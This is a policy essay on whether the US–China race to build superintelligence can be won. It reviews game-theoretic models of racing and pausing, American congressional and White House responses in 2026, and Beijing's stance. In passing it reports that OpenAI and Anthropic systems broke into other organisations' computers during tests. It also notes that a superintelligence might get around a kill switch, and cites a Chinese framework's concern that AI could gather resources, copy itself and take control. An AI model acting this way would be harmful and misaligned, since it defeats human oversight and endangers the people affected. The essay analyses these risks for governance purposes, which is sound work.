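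If pausing instead meant stopping completely, a state racing alone would be certain to win. If a world without superintelligence were also worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, a joint stop would make sense for both states when C was above about 2.3, whatever the gap. Stopping alone would never make sense, because the rival would win and run the same 15 percent risk. The threshold of 8.9 exists only because the state that pauses might still win.

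The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses similar assumptions. It concludes that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make a joint stop worth keeping for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The case for an agreement therefore doesn't rely on the details of the Roussel model, which matter only to the case for stopping unilaterally.

### If the risk is much lower

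Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk by judgement, after looking at recent expert surveys and an older one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The model depends only on the extra risk from racing, which is smaller if a careful project could also lose control.

Because the formula ties speed to danger, a state that lowers its risk to 1 percent gains very little speed by racing. Racing against an equal that pauses raises its chance of winning only from 50 to 52 percent. The fear needed for an agreement rises to 3.8, while the fear needed for a state to stop alone falls to 4.2, less than half its previous level.

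That link between speed and danger is doubtful. A long moratorium would cost a state its chance of winning even if the danger turned out to be small. If racing still gave an 82 percent chance of beating a pausing rival, but the winner had only a 1 percent chance of losing control, the thresholds would be much higher:

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Racer's chance of beating a pausing equal | C needed to pause together | C needed to pause alone |
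|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1% | 52% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 82% | 38 | 171 |

Someone who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad as losing to a rival should still support a joint pause in the last case, but should not stop alone. The risk of a disaster that killed many people but left governments standing might not justify even the joint pause.

### More than one round

Governments would make this choice repeatedly, and Abraham and colleagues study both a single decision and a long series of them. In their one-round model, a country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, and x is the chance that the slower country still comes first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 2.4, and a shared harm greater than 2.4 makes the race a coordination game.

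In the repeated version, each round either brings AGI or lets the countries earn a return from ordinary AI. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round and the shared harm is only 1. Joint caution can then last if a cautious country earns at least 0.16 more per round than it would by speeding up alone. If it would instead earn 0.2 more by speeding up, which seems at least as likely when customers want better products quickly, joint caution can last only if the harm is above 4.2.

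Over repeated rounds, each country can also promise to go slowly until the other speeds up, and then to punish it by racing for good. This threat works best while AGI is far away, because when AGI might arrive in the next round, a country that cheats may win before its rival can respond. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, so their model doesn't show how the threat would weaken as the technology improved.

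In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. The paper starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play, new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. The conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating dangers such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of the technology.

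### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective number that is the same for both states. Suppose instead that two equally capable states disagree about it, with A putting C at 5 and B putting it at 1. B will race whatever A does, so A should race too if it knows B's view. If A put C at 10, it would pause even though B would race, and B would have an 82 percent chance of winning.

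Even agreement on C may not prevent a race. If both states put C at 5 but each thinks the other puts it at 1, both will race. For restraint to hold, each government has to be afraid and know that the other is too, which is difficult when both have reasons to hide their plans.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Leaders may also expect more from winning than they used to, which would raise the thresholds.

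### An earlier model in which any safety level is possible

Roussel and colleagues built on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

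A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Reducing enmity to 0.75 lowers it to 33 percent, and five teams at full enmity raise it to 80 percent.

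Roussel and colleagues say they depart from this model by letting the harm from catastrophe (C) exceed the value of winning (W). The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the older model can express the same fear as low enmity. With an enmity of 0.1, the gap between losing and disaster is nine times the gap between winning and losing, which is equivalent to a C of 9 when W is 1.

In the Roussel model too, the choice depends only on the ratio of W to 1 + C. Persuading a government that defeat would be tolerable (a lower W) therefore promotes restraint just as well as persuading it that losing control would be terrible (a higher C). With C at 1, equal rivals would race if W were 1 but could keep a joint pause if W were 0.7.

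Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows both teams' capabilities. A team that learns its lead is narrow cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

This complicates Abraham and colleagues' argument that countries can cooperate only if they can verify each other's commitments. Inspectors who counted chips or examined training runs to check whether a rival had kept its promise would probably also learn how close it was to success. But the rise to 67 percent comes from a race without an agreement, and under an agreement, inspections might prevent more cheating than they provoked.

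### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger shared catastrophe does not discourage racing. Tan compares being the first state to deploy AGI with being the second. If the first state's system escapes control, both states suffer the same loss, so its size does not affect which position a state prefers.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of staying under control, each state loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the prize is worth 10, the first state to deploy can expect 5 from winning, minus 10 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for deployment, a total of −6. The other state can expect −10. Deploying first is better than coming second, but both states would prefer the 0 they would get if nobody deployed.

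With these numbers, a state goes first if the prize is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 22. Tan calls the range from 2 to 22 the "suicide region". If the loss from the catastrophe were 200 instead of 20, the region would run from 2 to 202. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect to lose by it.

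The calculation is correct, but the result depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. In the model, a state that waits only lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system first. The harm from a catastrophe also cancels out in the model by Abraham and colleagues once the rival is racing, yet they find that both countries can keep to a careful pace if that harm is large enough. Tan explains the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the "suicide region" describes a race already under way. But states in a race can still negotiate, and a model that never compares deployment with a joint halt cannot show that a halt would fail.

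Tan's treatment of time has a similar problem. Tan assumes that more safety research makes the system more likely to stay under control, but also that the rival deploys immediately, so waiting has no value.

The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In Tan's nuclear example, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. This assumes that the nuclear rival will hold back but the AI rival will not. If a leader were certain that enemy missiles were coming anyway, much of the harm from a nuclear winter would occur whether or not the leader struck first, so it would cancel out too. The cases may still differ because of Hunter Ash's point that a state left behind in AI cannot retaliate. The question is then whether anything else could make each side confident that the other would wait.

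In a policy version published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states will race even when catastrophe is likely because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. This contradicts the premise that catastrophe is worse than losing. In the example above, the state considers a catastrophe (−20) much worse than defeat without one (0), but it races because it thinks waiting will not prevent the catastrophe.

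Fear can even make a state race harder if the state thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose it gives its own system a 50 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's 40 percent. If the harm from catastrophe is still 20, going first reduces the expected harm by 2, more than the deployment cost of 1, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a limited AI disaster that frightened both governments might speed up the race.

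In the Roussel model, the same disaster could make an agreement possible by raising C from 1 to 5. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues allow the states to pause together. Tan notes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, but states would also have raced if their leaders did not believe the warnings.

Tan proposes stopping the race by changing the payoffs. One method is to make a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region entirely would take a penalty of twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit might still deter a company, even if it would not deter a government.

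The other method is to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe of 20, the winner would have to give its rival about 48 percent of the prize. This would reduce the fear of coming second, but a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise. Tan rejects voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a coordination game, however, a pause agreement does not need to change the payoffs, and governments able to enforce an almost equal division of the prize could probably enforce a pause too.

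## How American policymakers have answered the argument

American politicians were also divided in September 2026 over whether a rival would ever wait. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Congress returned from recess on 14 September. Its members disagreed both within and between parties about what to do, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

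### "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

President Trump rejected the argument that even the winner of an AI race would face catastrophe. In a post on 14 September, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In another post that day, which TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reproduces in full, he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

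Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a warning is usually more believable when it could cost the speaker money. The exception is when the regulation would hurt smaller competitors more. Fight for the Future, a campaign group that wants regulation, raised that possibility when it urged lawmakers not to write policies that protect the largest companies.

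Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was willing to consider the danger. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Cruz seems to assume that the robots would obey the country they belonged to. The people he was answering fear machines that obey nobody, and Americans would be no safer from those machines if an American company had built them.

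Cruz's fuller explanation was better. *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, a report in the Argentine outlet El Destape, says he claimed that China is putting no safety limits on AI and that the United States is only about six months ahead. He argued that if Washington shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months and then build a large lead, leaving the United States without the tools to defend itself. This counts against the United States stopping alone, but not against a halt in both countries. Cruz also asked for a balance between safety and innovation.

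Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, went further than Cruz. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". That would follow only if the new rules delayed American companies by more than their lead. A safety test that held up each new model by three weeks would delay them by far less than the lead Cruz estimated.

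These answers drew on a view that both parties already held. In *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Quaggin (2026) reported that both Republicans and Democrats at a congressional hearing in June favoured keeping America's lead. Two weeks later, two Republicans, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, warned that China was eroding that lead, as she reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*.

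### "Neither the US nor China wins"

The clearest statement of the shared-catastrophe argument by a member of Congress came from Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In late September he wrote to the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI that "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology", according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*.

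Khanna asked whether the companies were building systems that could improve themselves, how they tested their models, and whether they could shut an advanced system down. He also asked whether they would let independent inspectors in and help develop ways to verify an international agreement. The companies had not answered an earlier letter inviting them to slow down along with American companies. Khanna argued that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the two governments, an idea that members of Congress had examined at a hearing on 23 September.

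He sent another letter to the director of national intelligence, asking how well the United States could respond if someone lost control of an advanced AI system. He also asked what Xi Jinping and his party understand about the danger. American intelligence agencies faced a similar question in 1984, when they tried and failed to find out whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter. A rival's beliefs matter in a trust dilemma because a frightened government has reason to hold back only if it thinks its rival is frightened too.

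Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told a meeting in Washington on 15 September that "No one can win the AI arms race" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). The next day he compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where the winner is the first over the edge. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised the 15 September meeting. This links the campaign against a "suicide race" to a politician who makes the same argument, though it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

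Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, said at the same event that Reagan and Gorbachev had understood that nuclear war would be bad for both countries and had reached an arms agreement. He said Trump and Xi could do the same. The example is encouraging, but Reagan took years to reach an agreement. He was saying in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, and he spent the next five years building weapons before he signed the treaty.

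Republicans in office who have said that nobody wins are much harder to find. Several are worried about AI for other reasons or have not said why. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was listed as a speaker at the Future of Life Institute's meeting, as was Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

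Hawley called for new AI regulations without accepting the argument. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told a hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He distrusted the executives who said it did because they also wanted permission to work together and a role in writing the rules.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

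Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the last week of September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of the AI that the bill would ban. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Since matching human performance would be enough, the first definition seems to include much of what this field calls AGI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a higher threshold, a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

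The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the government could change each year. Companies could not train or modify such models, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some current AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI.

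The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but companies would have to stop before any were reached, whether or not China stopped too. This exposes the bill to the adversary argument.

MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports two answers from Casar. He said an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. He also said it would slow China directly, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. If he is right about the second point, China may need more than the six months Cruz estimated to catch up. But Chinese companies that could no longer copy American models could put more effort into their own research, so a pause might delay China without stopping it. The bill's permanent ban would therefore still need Chinese agreement to prevent a catastrophe.

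Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and Casar's party was divided over it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, appeared together on 8 October and both said that slowing AI down was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that "China's not going to stop" and that a global pause would be hard to enforce.

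### Kill switches, audits and lawsuits

Guthrie and Lieu still wanted companies to be able to turn off an AI system that had gone wrong. That summer Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill to require this, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, was preparing his own kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawmakers who took this middle position accepted that people might lose control of AI, but not that the race had to stop.

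| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would require | Would it stop the most advanced work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new department writes safety rules | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems, plus incident reports | No |
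| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Lori Trahan (Democrat); her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes | More incident reports, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps build new AI | No |
| Liability plan | Hawley (Republican) | Payment for damage by recklessly designed or recklessly used AI agents | No |

A kill switch appeals to both parties because it would slow companies very little, so the objection about China barely applies. It would have helped in the incidents of 2026, but a superintelligence might find a way around it. Trump seems to assume the switch will always work. When asked about killer robots in September, he said there would always be something to stop them, according to El Destape.

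Hawley's plan would also work better against small disasters than large ones. His examples were an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. The threat of a lawsuit could make companies more careful about such failures, and some of that care might prevent worse ones. But nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, causing more harm doesn't increase what it pays.

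Like missile defence in the 1980s, the kill switch is a technical remedy that lets politicians take the warning seriously without asking the rival for anything. Reagan accepted that a nuclear war might ruin everyone and concluded that the United States needed missile defence. Lieu and Guthrie conclude that companies need a way to switch AI off because they accept that it might escape control.

### Amodei's essay

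Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" gave politicians on both sides something to use. An open letter with almost the same title, "Pacing the Frontier", had appeared in July. Amodei warned that AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI and that, left unchecked, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social*, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these steps and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

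The essay then set a limit on how far democracies could slow down. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, explains in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei would let them slow only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thought that would be a grave danger because those projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies were "carefully preventing", and even if they avoided a disaster, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

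Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". Aschenbrenner had also proposed using a lead to work on safety. Under either plan, the lead could run out before anyone had learned to control the systems, unless China agreed to slow down too.

Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that the same systems will be obedient tools of the state. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions the risk of misalignment in Chinese projects before he mentions drones. A bigger problem is Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing that risk. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. If AI development could outpace everyone's ability to control it,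 a lead for the more careful companies may not bring safety.

The essay helps the case for American caution. Someone who shares Cruz's fear of China could still accept its argument, because the United States would slow down while staying ahead. The essay also answers Johnson, since rules that delayed the United States by less than its lead would not lose it the race.

But the essay weakens the case for an agreement with China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Keeping the gap as wide as possible is therefore a reasonable plan for slowing down alone, but a poor way to persuade the other side to join. It also gives Chinese officials a reason to treat American safety warnings as a bid for dominance.

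Lawmakers who want a halt can cite the essay's warning, and Casar pointed to statements by Altman and Amodei when he called for an agency like those that oversee nuclear technology. Lawmakers who want to keep racing can cite the essay's passage on China. Khanna's version of the argument is more useful to a negotiator, because he told Chinese companies that they had as much to lose as American ones and asked them to accept the same inspections.

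### What the White House accord concedes

On 29 September, fifteen days after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of six companies. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press story, names them as Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems, and the accord allowed for later regulation.

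This concedes that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems. Trump had written two weeks earlier that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, so signing marked a change in what he was willing to endorse. The word "superintelligence" also came from the people he had accused of spreading a hoax.

A person can support the accord without accepting that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because an auditor is useful even to someone who worries only about hacking or bad publicity. None of the measures the Associated Press describes would limit how powerful a system could be or how quickly a company could build it. The accord is also voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

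Outside auditors could still make the shared-catastrophe argument easier to test. If they found that companies could not reliably control their most advanced systems, officials would have evidence that didn't come from a campaigner or a competitor. Whether auditors could provide such evidence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits to be compulsory, warns that oversight is already becoming harder because AI systems do more of the work on their own and reveal less of their reasoning.

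### Who promoted the race with China

The belief that the United States is in a race with China has had wealthy supporters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea since 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

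Technology companies first used the warning that America could fall behind China to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Military suppliers then used the same warning to ask for money. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both called for more spending, won large contracts. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

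The research shows that companies made the argument and that some profited from it, but it is weaker evidence that they caused officials to believe it. Officials could read China's 2017 plan themselves, and Congress had worried about Chinese technology for years. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If so, the companies may have been using an existing fear.

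Many people who tell the story probably believe it, and Transformer grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Its account of the Biden administration supports this. The officials behind the 2022 limits on chip exports to China included Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, people around the administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. The fear of losing control of AI rests on some of the same assumptions, which led some people to want a race and others to want a halt.

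Business interests also differ. Export controls cost American chipmakers sales, so they are hard to explain as a favour to the whole industry. Huang, whose company wants to sell chips in China, told an interviewer in April that American and Chinese researchers needed to talk to each other, and blamed the lack of contact on treating China as an adversary. His interest in selling chips does not prove him wrong, just as Palantir's contracts do not prove that China is not racing.

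Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and a Georgetown research centre that the article names among the influences on Biden's policy.

### Votes and persuasion

By December 2026 politicians had said a great deal about AI but had voted on few AI bills. Senators from both parties spent weeks negotiating a safety bill, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the day of the White House accord that the talks had stalled. The Sanders–Casar bill went to committee, so members have not yet had to vote on whether to stop the race. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. The Senate did vote, 73 to 25, to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres.

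Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence.

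Even with the new majority, a strong law would be difficult to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Lieu has made clear that not every Democrat would vote for a halt.

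At the end of the year, limits on chip exports had the widest support of any measure. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, both Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding new restrictions to the annual defence bill. Supporters of a race want these limits to preserve the American lead. Sanders and Casar list export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. Hawks and doves also drew opposite lessons from nuclear winter, but both can vote for export limits, so their votes will be little guide to whether they think a race can be won.

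Politicians' statements don't show that the argument changed their minds either. Sanders and Casar were critics of large technology companies before they warned about superintelligence. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ends badly for everyone if the United States and China keep racing. The administration kept racing. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the scenario have since proposed that both countries agree to a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that his audience "is probably not going to listen".

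A better test would compare officials who have heard the argument with similar officials who have not. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff reported a similar experiment, on AI policy in general, in the *Policy Studies Journal* in 2023. They emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators, chose at random whether each message told a story or gave expert information, and counted who followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information. But the experiment measured attention, which may not change votes, and it did not test the claim that everyone loses an arms race.

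Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures in about six months. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This support shows that lawmakers from several parties will endorse the warning once someone explains it to them, but it is unclear how many already agreed, and those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse.

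The British result may not carry over to Washington, where a senator who calls for limits has to answer Cruz. British lawmakers can call for limits without giving up a lead, because Britain is not competing with China to build the first superintelligence.

American campaigners are also trying public pressure. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all work on the most advanced AI, with a budget of at least a million dollars. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Public opinion is favourable. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The freeze movement also had wide support, and Reagan began using its language even though he fought its main proposal in Congress. Trump had already signed an accord on superintelligence when Irreplaceable's campaign began.

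## China's position and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Brett Guthrie's claim that China won't stop fits what Beijing says about slowing down, but Chinese leaders have also warned about the danger. In June 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries had to work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to CBS News. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him making the same appeal at the White House on 24 September. He repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

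Chinese officials were already familiar with the idea. In September 2024 a government standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk that AI could gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people.

Xi's statements do not amount to the shared-catastrophe argument. A leader can want AI to stay under human control and still expect that the first country to achieve this will dominate the others. "Human control" is also easy to endorse, because nobody building AI says they want the opposite.

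The Foreign Ministry was less friendly to Amodei, whose essay called for slower development while democracies kept the largest possible lead. On 14 September, two days after he published it, the ministry said that "narratives of threat" served only to disrupt the global governance of AI. It was probably objecting to how he portrayed China, though it could also have meant warnings about AI itself.

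### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Chinese officials themselves complain mostly about chips.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the restriction economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片，中國外交部：中方此前已表明立場* (2026). *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* (蕭) reports that on 1 December the Commerce Ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that an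 American proposal to slow AI development is really another chip control.

Beijing also objects to American alliances in AI. When a reporter asked about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive blocs. A Chinese news agency reported the exchange (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

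The country that is behind has more to lose from a freeze. If China and the United States both stopped today, the United States would keep its lead. Reagan made the same objection to a nuclear freeze in 1982. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the gap between the two states is small, the follower will keep to a joint pause only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe seven times as high as the leader needs to.

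This explains how Beijing can accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, but the refusal also suggests a limit to Beijing's fear. If Chinese leaders were sure that a superintelligence would escape its builders' control, they would expect the United States to gain nothing from its lead, and a verified freeze would be in China's interest. Either they think the danger is manageable, or they doubt that the United States would keep its word.

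Beijing's suspicion of a freeze doesn't count against every limit. The two governments could agree on a ceiling above what either has reached, which would let China catch up before the limit applied. Washington would probably object that this favors its rival, as Beijing does to a freeze. If China proposed such a ceiling, that would be good evidence that it objects only to unequal terms. Complaints that a slowdown is unfair are weaker evidence, because a government that simply wanted to win would make them too.

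Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, suggests "AI safety in parallel" as a way around the problem. Each country would keep advancing the technology while reducing the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This requires no trust, and it could prevent accidents with a country's own systems. But each country would still be exposed to the other's mistakes, and both would still be tempted to skimp on safety.

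### Zeng Yi and other Chinese scientists

Some Chinese scientists go much further than their government. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper he shared with CBS News that the "hidden danger of human extinction" from AI is growing by the day. He had already signed the 2023 open letter from Tegmark's institute, and that July he warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

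Kwan Yee Ng, who works in Beijing for the safety consultancy Concordia AI, thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She recommends smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity, keeping AI away from terrorists, and holding low-level government talks on technical details. Her advice is about what Beijing would accept, so she could still agree with Zeng about the size of the danger.

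Much less is known about whether such people reach China's leaders. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, does hear from scientists, but Zheng Nanning, who lectured at its April 2025 study session on AI, is an engineer known for work on computer vision, not for warnings about extinction. Xi's language about loss of control resembles Zeng's, but Xi could have taken it from his own officials or from foreign news.

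The evidence of scientists' influence is stronger in the Soviet case, where von Hippel could name decisions that Velikhov and his colleagues affected, such as allowing American earthquake sensors at a Soviet test site. Nobody has publicly linked a Chinese decision on AI to Zeng or his institute in that way.

### From Geneva to Washington

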